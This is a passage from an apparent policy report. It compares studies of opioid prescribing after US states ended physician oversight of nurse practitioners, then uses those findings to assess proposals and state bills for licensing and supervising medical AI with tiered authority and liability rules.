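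Cusimano and Maestas studied high-risk opioid prescribing using Blue Cross Blue Shield insurance claims for adults aged 18 to 64. They compared six states that gave NPs independence between 2014 and 2019 (Connecticut, Delaware, Minnesota, Nebraska, Virginia and West Virginia) with ten neighboring states that did not. They included only people who had stayed insured for six years around the change, so the same patients appear before and after it. They counted a prescription as high-risk if it lasted more than seven days, exceeded 50 MME a day, or overlapped with a sedative or another drug that slows the central nervous system. Opioids and sedatives taken together can stop a person's breathing.

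Opioid prescriptions changed by an estimated 0.00 per 100 members a month, against an average of 4.9. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.12, which rules out a change of more than about 2.5 percent in either direction. Overlapping prescriptions fell by 0.03 from an average of 0.7, but the interval, −0.11 to 0.05, is consistent with anything from a 16 percent fall to a 7 percent rise. Long and high-dose prescriptions did not change significantly either, even among patients who had not had an opioid in the previous six months.

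Currie and colleagues used pharmacy data on about 2 billion opioid prescriptions from 2006 to 2018, covering every kind of payer, to study 11 states that began letting NPs prescribe controlled substances independently between 2009 and 2015. Over the next three years, opioid prescriptions rose by 38 per 1,000 residents, or 7.6 percent. The p-value was 0.053, so if the law had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time. Prescriptions for controlled anti-anxiety drugs rose by 5.9 percent. The largest rise, 15.7 percent (p < 0.001), was in same-day prescriptions of an opioid and a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative that includes Valium, by one clinician to the same patient. Currie and colleagues see signs, however, that this practice was already rising in these states before the law changed.

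General practice physicians wrote 54 percent of the extra opioid prescriptions, NPs about 6 percent, and physicians in other specialties the rest. The number of clinicians who regularly prescribed opioids did not change, so the rise came from existing prescribers. Almost all of the general practitioners' extra prescriptions went to patients who had not received an opioid in the previous six months and might otherwise never have started.

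Currie and colleagues also found 10.3 more deaths a year per million people from overdoses involving prescription opioids, an increase of 21.8 percent (p = 0.017). The data did not show whose prescriptions were involved, but the researchers think physicians' prescriptions were the main cause because NPs added so few. The result implies about one death for every 4,000 extra prescriptions, compared with a national average of one for every 16,000 in 2012. They argue that prescriptions written only because of the law are riskier than average, and that benzodiazepine prescriptions, which also rose, add to the danger.

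They estimate that the laws contributed to nearly 30,000 deaths between 2006 and 2018, which is probably much too high. They multiplied their rate of 10.3 deaths per million by 2.8 billion person-years, about two thirds of the US population over those 13 years. By their own count, only 27 states (including the District of Columbia) had such laws by 2018, and California, Texas and Florida were not among them. The rate itself does not depend on this calculation, but a 2019 study by Grecu and Spector found that opioid-related deaths fell when states expanded NPs' prescribing authority, according to Shakya and Plemmons in *Scope of Practice and Opioid Prescribing Behavior of Nurse Practitioners*.

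| | McMichael | Cusimano and Maestas | Currie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | All payers | Commercially insured, aged 18 to 64 | All payers |
| Period | 2011–2018 | Six years around each law | 2006–2018 |
| States that changed their law | 10 or 14 (his 2020 article gives both) | 6 | 11 |
| Comparison group | Other states | 10 neighboring states | Counties in other states |
| What they measured | MME per prescriber | Prescriptions per insured person | Prescriptions per resident |
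| Trend control | No | No | Yes, for each county |
| Change in opioid prescribing | −5% | 0% | +7.6% |
| Physicians' prescribing | Fell | Not reported separately | Rose |

### Why the estimates differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. McMichael's estimate averages percentage changes across prescribers, so a physician who writes ten opioid prescriptions a year counts as much as one who writes a thousand. The average prescriber can cut back while total prescribing stays the same or grows, especially if a few heavy prescribers write more. The other two studies count prescriptions per person, which is closer to what matters for public health.

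In an appendix, Currie and colleagues reran the analysis from McMichael's 2020 article on their own data and then changed one choice at a time. With his law dates and method, the fall in the number of patients who received opioids from each physician shrank from about 3 percent to 1 percent, and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. They could match his precision by treating each prescriber as a separate piece of evidence, but they treated prescribers in the same state as related because a law changes for a whole state at once. This makes the estimates less certain. McMichael's article describes a correction for both state and prescriber.

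They then replaced his law dates with the corrected list he later published with Sara Markowitz. The small decreases in opioid prescriptions and patients became small increases, none of them statistically significant. The increases grew when the researchers used raw counts instead of logarithms, and again when they looked only at general practitioners. The logarithms were a problem because about 30 percent of McMichael's yearly records showed no opioid prescriptions. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so he added one to every value first, and the choice of that arbitrary constant can change the result.

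The appendix also argues that McMichael miscalculated MME by adding up the average daily dose of each prescription instead of its total dose. Given how much opioid medicine manufacturers shipped in 2011, his average of about 8,000 MME per prescriber would imply 45 million physicians, and the country has about a million. His own table supports the criticism, because the average physician in it prescribed 7,624 MME over 2,741 days of supply. That is under 3 MME a day, or less than half of one 5-milligram oxycodone tablet. The same doubt probably applies to his 2021 article, which the appendix does not discuss but which uses the same prescriptions and main measure. His data are better evidence that prescribing did not surge than that it fell.

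The rise in general practitioners' opioid prescribing that Currie and colleagues found depends heavily on their control for trends. They added the control because nurse practitioners' prescribing was already on a different path in the states that later changed their laws. General practitioners' prescribing showed no such difference, so the estimate for them without the control should be about as credible as the one with it. In their appendix, Currie and colleagues estimate that the law led each general practitioner to write 8.7 more opioid prescriptions a year without the control (p = 0.20) and 20.9 more with it (p = 0.046). They say that adding the control does not meaningfully change their conclusions, and that other ways of handling trends gave similar or larger effects. Even so, the estimate without the control could easily be due to chance.

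Their finding that physicians also prescribed stronger doses deserves less weight. They report that general practitioners' opioid prescriptions averaged 388 MME a day before the law changes. Cusimano and Maestas found an average of 43.7 MME and report that fewer than one prescription in 10,000 exceeded 480. Differences between the patients are unlikely to explain a ninefold gap.

Differences in insurance may explain some of the remaining disagreement. According to the adoption dates in *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes* (Ahn 2025), four of Cusimano and Maestas's six states changed their laws in 2014 or 2015, so Currie and colleagues probably studied them too. But Cusimano and Maestas observed only people who kept the same commercial insurance for six years, so someone who became addicted and lost their job and its insurance would have dropped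 out of the data. If extra prescribing mainly reached people with unstable lives, Cusimano and Maestas would have missed it. However, the type of insurance does not explain the gap between their result and McMichael's, since he found a 6 percent fall among commercially insured patients and they found no fall.

The laws in the six states were also less sweeping than the word "independence" suggests. According to Ahn, Virginia removed physician oversight only for NPs with at least five years of full-time experience, and West Virginia still barred NPs from prescribing Schedule II drugs. Cusimano and Maestas followed each state for only two years, and nearly all the NPs in that period had previously worked under physician oversight. They warn that NPs who start their careers without it might behave differently.

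Cusimano and Maestas's study is strong evidence that removing the requirement had little short-run effect on opioid prescribing for working-age adults with steady insurance. Currie and colleagues give good reason to worry about patients outside that group, particularly those who receive opioids and sedatives together, but their 7.6 percent estimate for total opioid prescribing is less certain than its precision suggests.

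Shakya and Plemmons instead followed NPs who moved from one state to another. All of the states let NPs prescribe Schedule II drugs, but only some let them practice without physician involvement. NPs who moved to a state with full independence did not prescribe significantly more opioids to Medicare patients than those who moved between states without it. They concluded that independence does not compromise safety. But with only 844 observations, the 95 percent interval for the change in opioid prescriptions runs from a fall of about 40 percent to a doubling, so the study is weak evidence either way.

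### Competition for patients

Currie and colleagues conclude that physicians prescribed more opioids after states removed physician oversight of nurse practitioners, even though the change in the law did not apply to physicians. They attribute this to competition and set out their explanation in a simple mathematical model.

In the model, a physician decides how readily to prescribe something that patients want but the physician has doubts about. Being more lenient attracts or retains patients, but it makes each one less rewarding to treat because the prescribing seems medically unwise. The physician's total reward is the number of patients multiplied by the reward from each. It is highest where a little more leniency would raise the number of patients by the same percentage as it lowered the reward from each.

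When nurse practitioners gain independence, patients have more places to go. Each physician has fewer patients, so one more patient is a larger percentage gain. Patients can also switch more easily, so lenient prescribing attracts more of them. Both changes increase the percentage gain from leniency, so the physician prescribes more readily until the two percentages match again.

By the same logic, competition should reduce services that physicians like to provide but patients would rather avoid. Currie and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found fewer cesarean sections after states relaxed their rules for nurse midwives. Whether competition helps patients therefore depends on whether what they want is good for them.

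Competition can also arise within a clinic. Many physicians earn a bonus based on the number of patients they see, and clinics often credit a supervised NP's visits to the supervising physician. Once the NP is independent, the physician may lose that credit and have to attract more patients to make up for it.

Three findings support this explanation. General practitioners' opioid prescribing rose about 47 percent more in counties that began with more NPs per general practitioner, where competition should have been strongest. General surgeons, who hardly compete with NPs, did not change their prescribing. General practitioners also did not write many more prescriptions for drugs outside the law's scope, such as antibiotics and blood pressure medicines.

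The researchers also ruled out some other explanations. General practitioners did not have more time with Medicare patients or see sicker ones, and drug companies did not pay them more. Visits per general practitioner fell by about 2 percent, which is consistent with their losing patients.

Competition explains some of the evidence less well. Same-day prescribing of opioids and benzodiazepines, which rose most clearly overall, did not rise significantly more where NPs were more common. Emergency physicians wrote 6 percent more opioid prescriptions, although patients in an emergency seldom shop around for a doctor. Competition plausibly explains why general practitioners changed their prescribing, but other differences between the states may have contributed.

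The model applies to any new competitor, not only nurses. If the model is right, an AI system that prescribes cautiously could still make the physicians around it less cautious. A study of only the system's own prescriptions would miss this effect.

### How physicians carried out the oversight

A state can remove only the oversight that its physicians were providing, and surveys of nurses suggest this was often very little. The largest survey, reported in Martin and Alexander's *The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements*, covered 8,701 advanced practice nurses, four in five of them NPs, in 29 states that required some form of oversight. In late 2017, 57 percent of those who answered the question said their supervising physician reviewed medical records. Half communicated with the physician in person at least once a month, and 62 percent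 did so by phone, text or email.

Nurses often sought advice themselves. In the previous month, 94 percent had discussed at least one patient with a member of their physician team, and 79 percent had referred at least one patient to the team. Consultation was much more common than the formal review the law relied on. NPs can keep asking colleagues for advice after a state drops its requirement, and many still work beside physicians. Currie and colleagues found that the share of general practitioners with at least one NP at the same address rose from 62 percent in 2014 to 67 percent in 2018.

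Oversight also varied in ways that had little to do with need. Rudner and Kung (2017), in *An Assessment of Physician Supervision of Nurse Practitioners*, surveyed NPs in Florida about how often a physician was on site, how many records the physician reviewed and how many patients required a consultation. More experienced NPs generally had less oversight, but some with no experience had none, and some with more than 20 years of experience had a great deal.

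A newer survey of 1,486 NPs in North Carolina had worse results. According to JUCM's *NPs Have Little Interaction With Supervising Physicians*, 45 percent said their supervising physician never reviewed their care plans or notes, and 35 percent said the physician had not been on site in the past six months. The state requires regular documented quality meetings, so some of these agreements may have met the rules only on paper.

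The state can't easily detect this without seeing the documents. Florida's nursing board no longer receives or reviews the protocols that set out the supervision, according to Turitzin's *How many charts must a collaborating physician review for a Florida NP*.

All of these surveys rely on reports from nurses, many of whom dislike physician oversight. In North Carolina, 60 percent disagreed that a supervising physician helped them practice effectively. Two NPs conducted that survey, and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing designed the one in 29 states, so physicians might describe the same relationships differently. But even if well over half of physicians actually reviewed records, many NPs were practicing without a check that the law appeared to provide.

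Cusimano and Maestas suggest this as one explanation for their result. Independence may have removed paperwork while NPs went on working much as before, or physicians may not have overseen them carefully. Physicians may also have cut their own risky prescribing by enough to hide an increase among NPs. The study can't separate these explanations, but in each case it measures the effect of ending oversight as physicians practiced it. It does not show what would have happened if physicians had read every chart, or even one in ten.

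Rules that copy the collaborative tier for AI agents should therefore specify how much review is required, because an agreement that leaves this open may add no safety.

Martin and Alexander found that 20 percent of nurses under an agreement with a physician, or their employers, paid the physician for it. Only about 4 percent of the nurses paid out of their own pockets to maintain an agreement. They paid a median of $500 a month, with amounts ranging from $4 to $4,167. Starting an agreement cost a median of $650, although one fee was $50,000. Payment is usually a flat fee or an hourly rate, according to *Advanced Practice Provider Supervision* (2025).

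Nurses in rural areas had 52 percent higher odds of paying a fee than those in cities, after adjustment for workplace and other factors. The odds were also more than twice as high when the physician worked in a different building, which would have made supervision harder.

McMichael retells a New York Times story about Murlene Osburn, a nurse in rural Nebraska who trained as a psychiatric NP because psychiatrists would not work in her area. State law at the time required her to find a supervising physician. The nearest one who could do it was a seven-hour drive away and wanted $500 a month. Nebraska later dropped the requirement, and she began to see patients.

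### Gains in access to care

Independence was supposed to help patients like Osburn's, and most studies find that it does. Ahn's review of earlier work lists more office visits, more routine checkups and vaccinations, and fewer emergency department visits. Markowitz and Adams found that in states without oversight requirements, nurses worked more hours and more of them were self-employed. Most of their other decisions about work, such as whether to move to another state, changed little, so the extra care seems to come from NPs who already live in a state.

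The effects on health are less clear. Ahn used a national survey of medical care to compare states that granted independence between 2010 and 2019 with states that did not. Patients with three or more chronic conditions began to see NPs more often and primary care physicians less often, but healthier patients did not. Diagnoses of common chronic illnesses such as high blood pressure, diabetes and arthritis increased. Patients also rated their own health slightly lower, and the sickest visited emergency rooms more often, which contradicts some earlier findings.

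More diagnoses may mean that NPs caught previously unnoticed illnesses, and people who have just learned they have diabetes may rate their health lower without being any sicker. Ahn also considers less favorable explanations, including overdiagnosis and poor treatment. NPs prescribed more medicines after independence, and there was little evidence that they followed guidelines on antibiotics. That fits the high rates of antibiotic prescribing in other studies, though NPs' rates were also high under supervision.

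Physicians' groups doubt that independence sends NPs where they are most needed. Smith (2026) reported in an American Medical Association news article, *With expanded scope, where do NPs practice?*, that research found nearly 60 percent of Florida's NPs working outside primary care after the state's 2020 law, which was meant to expand primary care. That figure alone does not show whether the law failed, since the share in primary care might have been smaller without it.

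The clearest gains are in mental health, where a shortage of psychiatrists leaves many patients with nobody to prescribe for them. In a 2019 study, the economists Alexander and Schnell found that mental health improved when states let NPs independently prescribe unscheduled drugs, which include most antidepressants. Cusimano and Maestas, who cite the study, add that Medicaid patients gained better access to mental health services while overall opioid prescribing did not change.

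Schnell also co-wrote the study that found more overdose deaths. The two results are compatible because they concern different drugs. Letting nurse practitioners prescribe antidepressants independently helped patients who had gone without treatment. The possible harm came later, when states extended that independence to opioids and sedatives. A state can grant the first without the second, as Michigan has.

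## How would the prescribing tiers be applied to medical AI?

Four proposals since 2022, three from academics and one from a think tank, would give medical AI graded authority much like that of NPs. Many states let an NP work independently after a set number of hours, but none of the proposals relies on time alone. They would base authority on how risky an AI system's work is, how well it performs, or both. They differ on who should grant the authority and who should answer for mistakes. In 2026, Idaho and Iowa considered bills modeled on the think tank's text, but neither state passed one.

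### A level of oversight for each product

Morrell and colleagues wrote about products that diagnose and treat patients without a clinician's input. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such software as a medical device, but they thought device rules would miss too much once a product was in use. The FDA estimates that people report only 0.5 percent of incidents with medical devices, and a report can take months to process. The users would be patients, who can't judge a diagnosis as well as a physician can. Morrell and colleagues therefore wanted to keep the device rules and add a physician to oversee the product where it is used.

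The FDA would choose one of three levels of oversight when it reviewed a product for sale. Products at the independent level could work without a physician, but only for the functions and kinds of patients the FDA had allowed. At the collaborative and supervisory levels, the product would work under a written protocol with a physician.

The protocol would serve the same purpose for a product as a collaborative practice agreement does for an NP. The physician would use it to record which of the product's functions to switch on and how someone will check its decisions. A clinic might let a product treat ordinary high blood pressure on its own but involve a physician when the patient has recently had a heart attack. The physician would have to work at the practice, specialize in the same field as the product and be trained to oversee it. Manufacturers would have to build in the switches and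 monitoring tools, and the FDA could keep products without them off the market. As in Arkansas, the clinic would store the protocol on site, and a regulator could revoke both the protocol and the physician's right to oversee AI.

Morrell and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two levels with a product that diagnoses ear infections and prescribes antibiotics. Under a collaborative protocol, a physician might review every tenth prescription, or every prescription for a child. Under a supervisory protocol, a physician would have to review every diagnosis and prescription before it took effect.

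The supervisory level is much stricter than the Florida law it follows, under which physicians rarely approve individual prescriptions. Morrell and colleagues turned a phrase in Florida's statute about "directing the specific course of medical treatment" into a requirement for prior approval of everything. They accept that a product at this level is not really autonomous.

The collaborative level is closer to NP law and has the same weakness, since the physician decides how much to review and the proposal sets no minimum. Even a physician who samples diligently would miss most errors. If one prescription in 200 were wrong, a physician who read every tenth would catch about one of the ten errors in every 2,000 prescriptions, and the other nine would reach patients. Sampling can reveal that a product has a problem, but it protects few of the patients affected before the problem is found.

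### Risk, evidence and software updates

To set the minimum level of oversight, Morrell and colleagues borrowed a scale from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The scale ranks medical software by how directly it determines care and how serious the patient's condition is. Autonomous products always rank high for their influence on care, so their category depends on the condition:

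| Patient's condition | Risk category | Minimum oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | II | Independent |
| Serious | III | Collaborative |
| Critical | IV | Supervisory |

The FDA could require more oversight than the minimum if the evidence for a product was limited, or if its training data left out the kinds of patients it would treat. Oversight should loosen as the evidence improves. Under the proposal, the best evidence would come from studies that mimic clinical conditions, for example by having physicians and the product assess the same patients separately. The proposal includes no formula for weighing good evidence against high risk. States and hospitals could add restrictions but could not go below the FDA's level.

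By law, a nurse practitioner's prescribing authority mostly doesn't depend on how well that person prescribes. Under the proposal, two AI products that treat the same illness could get different levels of authority if one had better evidence behind it. Judging each product on its own evidence probably suits AI better than the approach used for nurse practitioners.

Software also changes faster than a nurse does. For products that keep learning from new data, the FDA would reconsider the level of oversight only if a change both went beyond what the manufacturer had told the agency to expect and gave the product a new use. An update that made the ear-infection product worse at treating ear infections would not give it a new use, so the FDA would not reconsider its oversight. The overseeing physician would have to notice the decline, perhaps by reviewing one prescription in ten.

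Morrell and colleagues expect AI products to improve access to care, probably by more than independent NPs have, because a product, unlike an NP, can treat many patients in many places at once. They count this only as a benefit, although a faulty product would also reach all of those patients.

At the time, Morrell had just finished a master's degree in bioethics, Shachar directed a health law center at Harvard, and Weiss was chief medical officer of a Boston hospital that might one day use such products. They declared no conflicts of interest. A grant from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk, paid for part of Shachar's work.

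### Licensing the AI system

Shachar returned to the idea in November 2025 with Eric Bressman, a hospital physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and two other researchers. Their JAMA Internal Medicine article, *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, proposed licensing generative AI as states license clinicians. They reasoned, according to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute where Bressman is a fellow, that device rules work best when one manufacturer builds a tool for one narrow task. A medical chatbot may run on one company's model that a second company has adapted and others have extended with plug-ins, leaving nobody clearly accountable.

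Bressman and colleagues used supervised NPs and physician assistants as their precedent. According to Medical Dialogues' *From software to practitioner*, a developer would first apply for a core license for the base model. The model would have to pass technical tests, which the researchers compare to national board exams, and then work under supervision in selected hospitals, as a physician does in residency. The license would specify the system's functions, the patients it could serve and its level of autonomy.

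Each hospital would then decide which of the licensed functions to allow, as it decides which procedures a surgeon may perform there. It could switch the system off if results fell below its thresholds. Developers would run updated tests every year and report how patients fared. A licensing board could put a system on probation, order a software fix or suspend its license, and it would publish a list of disciplined models.

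The license covers each function separately, so a system might interpret some images on its own but need a clinician's approval to change a prescription, much as Michigan varies nurse practitioners' prescribing authority by drug.

Bressman and colleagues would ideally give the job to a new federal board. The FDA would still assess systems before sale, which would spare developers from applying to 50 states. State medical boards could handle later oversight and discipline.

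In a reply in the same journal, Rittenberg and colleagues accepted that generative AI can make mistakes like a person's, from missing knowledge or a lapse of judgment. But they thought the proposal left critical details open, including who would take responsibility. They also expected that some central regulation would still be necessary, because someone would have to test each model for its particular dangers before use.

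### A license that expires

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a more ambitious proposal in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (JAMA, April 2026), which covers AI agents that decide on care without a clinician reviewing each case.

In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman described how a license might work at a rural clinic that had lost most or all of its physicians. The AI system would have to score at or above the median of recent human test takers on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. The supervised period is the more important test, because an exam score alone is weak evidence that a system will work reliably.

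If the system did well enough, it would receive a license for a defined scope in that clinic. It might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The license would last one or two years, and the system would be monitored throughout. Unlike an NP who has completed the required hours, it would have to keep showing that it performs well enough.

Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, to run the scheme. The office's certificates would bind the states, but states would keep control over scope of practice, supervision and enforcement.

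Unlike Morrell and colleagues, Bergman wants AI to take over some of physicians' work. He argues that AI that only makes clinicians more productive can't close a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians, because it still depends on how many clinicians there are. In his view, only systems that handle some care with little or no supervision add capacity.

Emanuel expects that as AI becomes more accurate, human oversight of its decisions could make results worse (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). As an invented example, suppose an AI system makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. If a physician reviews them all, corrects 10 of the mistakes and wrongly changes 20 of the 980 good decisions, patients end up with 30 mistakes instead of 20.

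If the physician had wrongly changed only five good decisions, review would have cut the mistakes to 15. Review helps when the physician's overrides are right more often than wrong, and that could vary by type of decision. The NP tiers rest on the assumption that more oversight is at least as safe as less, and someone would have to test whether that is true for medical AI.

Bressman, Bergman and their co-authors mostly work at universities. Both groups want a supervised trial period for new systems, and Bressman's group would hold it in health systems with AI expertise, so their own institutions could expect a large role.

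### The Cicero Institute's model bill

*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a bill from the Cicero Institute, would license companies as a new type of health care provider. The institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, drafts bills for state legislatures. Whether a company needs a license depends on how much its AI does alone and how serious the patient's condition is. The bill has three main grades of license, L1 to L3.

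| Patient's condition | AI gives information | AI gives advice | AI acts under supervision | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | No license | No license | No license, or L2 if it orders drugs, tests or devices | L3 |
| Chronic or non-critical | No license | No license | L2 | L3 |
| Critical or time-sensitive | No license | L1 | L2 | L3 |

The grid looks like the risk categories used by Morrell and colleagues, who would always require a physician to approve decisions about critical conditions. Under the Cicero bill, by contrast, a more serious condition can mean that a company needs a license, but it doesn't limit the AI's autonomy. A company with an L3 license could treat critical conditions without anyone supervising individual cases, if its approved scope included those conditions.

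Like many NP laws, the bill restricts which drugs can be ordered. Companies with L2 and L3 licenses could order prescription drugs but no controlled substances. This ban is wider than Oklahoma's for NPs, which covers only Schedule II.

Every company would begin with a provisional license, normally for two years. To get a full license, it would have to show that its AI performed at least as well as a "reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same specialty. It could also move from L2 to L3 with good enough safety data. The state would still have to turn the "reasonably prudent" standard into numbers. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, which develops guidelines for the field, asked at a conference whether 95, 80 or 70 percent accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis,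 and said that nobody knew.

During the provisional period, the state could confine a company to certain counties, cap its number of patients or require physicians to confirm a set number of its decisions. With a physician's referral or attestation, the company could exceed the geographic limits and caps to treat any consenting patient who lived in an area short of health professionals, had several chronic illnesses or couldn't see a suitable clinician soon enough. In a state with many such patients, a cap might restrict little.

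Several other provisions would limit the regulators. The state would have 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 if the company's research plans needed ethical review. If it missed the deadline, the company could get a provisional license for up to 90 days by swearing that it met the requirements. A general rule that significantly restricted licensed AI would need evidence of a safety risk and a two-thirds vote of an advisory board. The governor would appoint the board's nine members, and only four would have to be clinicians. Medical and nursing boards could not restrict the use of licensed AI services.

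The bill's record-keeping rule also goes further than most NP agreements. Companies would keep a copy of every version of their software for two years so that an auditor could rerun the logic behind a past decision. The rule exempts parts the company can't access, such as another company's general-purpose language model, which in many products would be the part that produced the decision.

The Cicero Institute argues that two-thirds votes stop "professional turf wars" from deciding what AI may do. The worry is reasonable, because physicians have a financial stake in supervising NPs. But the institute also tells legislators that the bill would give investors the certainty they need. The physician Azra Bihorac points out in *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) that the damages cap, the voting rule and the insurance provisions serve the economic interests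 of AI companies.

A nearly identical text, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, has appeared among the draft policies of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses. A member submitted the draft. Drafts become official ALEC policy only after a task force votes on them and legislators on the board approve them.

### Device or clinician?

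Joshua Sharfstein, a former principal deputy commissioner of the FDA, objects to licensing AI agents as if they were clinicians. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) summarizes his September 2026 article in JAMA Health Forum. He wrote that an agent is "a technology product sold for profit" and can affect more people's health in one day than any licensed clinician. He wants independent checks of companies' claims about their products and careful control of the conditions in which people use them. For example, patients might reasonably trust an agent that their physician recommended to adjust their blood pressure medicine, but the situation would be different if anyone could use the same agent without a physician.

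Supporters of licensing answer that the FDA designed its process for static products, such as imaging algorithms, and not for systems that keep improving. An opinion article that Penn LDI (2026) republished from the news site STAT called the process "structurally unfit" for autonomous clinical AI for this reason.

The two sides differ less than this suggests. Morrell and colleagues would have the FDA assign the tiers, and Bressman and colleagues would keep the FDA's review before sale. Both want licensing or oversight to cover what happens after sale, when device rules are weakest. H.R. 238, a bill Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress in January 2025, would also combine the two by letting AI count as a practitioner able to prescribe drugs only if the state authorized it and the FDA approved it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025).

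The Cicero bill is the exception, because one class of its license covers services that do not rely on FDA clearance. The theory is that AI that treats patients is practicing medicine, which states regulate. The bill also disclaims any conflict with federal device law, so a company with a state license might still need the FDA's permission. If a state did bypass the FDA, patients would depend on the state's own testing, which would have to happen within the 90-day limit.

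The AMA's own framework for AI agents, published in October 2026, holds that AI should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance. The framework uses the word "licensure," but Nonalgorithmic notes that a footnote defines this as permission to operate in a defined clinical capacity, not a license to practice medicine. The AMA would therefore license a function rather than a provider, which is what the Cicero Institute would license. The AMA has also called for FDA oversight of generative AI in proportion to its risk.

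The AMA's standard for AI is a better standard than the hours of training it stressed when it argued against NP independence. Requiring evidence of good prescribing from both NPs and AI systems would be more consistent, although hard to apply to an NP with few patients.

### Who would be liable

Each proposal gives a different answer to the question of who pays when an AI system harms a patient.

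| Proposal | Who would be liable |
|---|---|
| Morrell and colleagues | Probably the developer and the hospital for independent products; possibly the overseeing physician for others |
| Bressman and colleagues | The supervising clinician and the hospital for higher-risk functions or restricted licenses; the developer as autonomy grows |
| Cicero Institute | The licensed company, with a cap on non-economic damages, such as for pain, while its license is provisional |
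| AMA | Each party for what it controls: developers for design, health systems for deployment, physicians for their own judgment |

Morrell and colleagues drew on NP law, under which patients can sue a physician who supervised an NP inadequately. They did not know whether courts would apply the same standard to AI. A physician who could be liable for an AI product's mistakes has a reason to read its prescriptions carefully, but also a reason to refuse to oversee it.

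Under the Cicero bill, every L2 or L3 company would have a physician as medical director, but that role alone would not make the physician liable for what the AI did. The cap on damages would not apply to gross negligence, and patients could still recover all their economic losses. The company would need malpractice insurance that reflected how many patients it saw. The bill's example, $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, would cover only three claims at the full limit.

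Bihorac's objection is about discipline more than money. A medical board can question a physician about a decision and revoke the physician's license. The Cicero license would bind a company, which a regulator could fine or close, but software would make the decisions. Under every NP tier, there is a person the state can sanction. In the version of the tiers that Morrell and colleagues propose, that person is the overseeing physician, but an independent product has no such person.

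State lawmakers have not settled liability for AI tools. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counted about 20 bills on the subject that year, none of which had passed by midyear.

### Boards, physicians and nurses

Morrell and colleagues suggested that state medical boards could police the protocols, since they already regulate the physicians who would sign them. They were unsure whether boards would want the job or could do it. As an alternative, they suggested that Medicare and Medicaid could refuse to pay for AI care without a proper protocol. A physician who billed for it anyway might be liable for defrauding the government.

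The boards may want more of a say than the Cicero bill would give them. Utah's medical board objected in April 2026 that the state had started a trial of AI prescription renewals without consulting it. In December, the Federation of State Medical Boards called for tighter oversight and accountability for AI tools that diagnose patients or renew prescriptions (Landi, 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*). The federation wants standards like those for physicians, but each state's board would have to adopt them. It is also unclear whether boards used to investigating individual clinicians could examine software.

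Physicians' groups mostly want a physician in charge. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* gives the association's policy that AI cannot hold a physician's license. The Texas Medical Association opposes AI as an independent tool for diagnosis or prescribing. It brought the issue to the AMA, which adopted a policy that AI tools for such work must be part of a physician-led team, according to the Texas group's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. Under these policies, AI would never reach the independent tier. Physicians have a financial interest here, as they do in the dispute over NPs, so their position calls for the same caution.

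Nursing organizations have put more weight on responsibility and relationships with patients. The International Council of Nurses holds that nurses are personally accountable for their practice and that AI should support human relationships, not replace them. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) cite this position in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of 28 reports on AI agents and similar systems. Only 13 of the reports described a system that clearly acted as an agent, and only two of those evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care. The patient-facing systems in clinical use left decisions to professionals. El Arab and colleagues found no evidence that AI could practice nursing autonomously, and no study of how anyone was held accountable for an AI system's error or made amends to the patient.

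That is weak support for an independent tier in nursing, though it concerns a small and mixed group of systems. It also means that proposals about liability and discipline have not really been tested.

### What the states have done

States have passed many laws on AI in health care, but very few on how much authority to give it. Legislators introduced more than 280 bills in the first half of 2026, and by the end of July governors had signed 33 of them in 22 states, according to Tanner. Manatt Health found that most of the new laws dealt with chatbots, insurers' use of AI, and telling patients when AI is involved.

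Idaho and Iowa came closest to creating a license for medical AI. Bills in both states copied the Cicero Institute's two-year provisional license and its tiers of autonomy. Iowa's *House Study Bill 766* would have put the new providers under a "board of autonomous medical practice." Both legislatures adjourned without passing the bills. Nonalgorithmic expects similar bills in more states in 2027, when lobbyists plan to campaign in several states at once.

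The clearest restrictions concern mental health. Illinois led in August 2025 with a law that bars AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own or writing treatment plans without a clinician's review, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Illinois bans AI therapy without clinician oversight*. Colorado and Maine passed similar laws in 2026 that limit therapists' use of AI to administrative and supporting work. Vermont requires a mental health professional to review and approve any service that AI helps provide. The Colorado and Maine laws are stricter than the supervisory level Morrell and colleagues described, because they bar AI from conducting therapy with a patient even if a therapist reads everything afterward. They resemble a state's ban on prescribing a class of drugs more than its supervision rules.

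In 2026, California's legislature went beyond mental health and sent Governor Gavin Newsom AB 1979, which would bar clinics, physicians' offices and other health facilities from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Licensing boards would enforce the ban, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026). In Illinois, *SB2993* would penalize physicians who let AI prescribe without keeping full control of the prescription. The bill's last recorded action was a referral in the state senate in February 2026.

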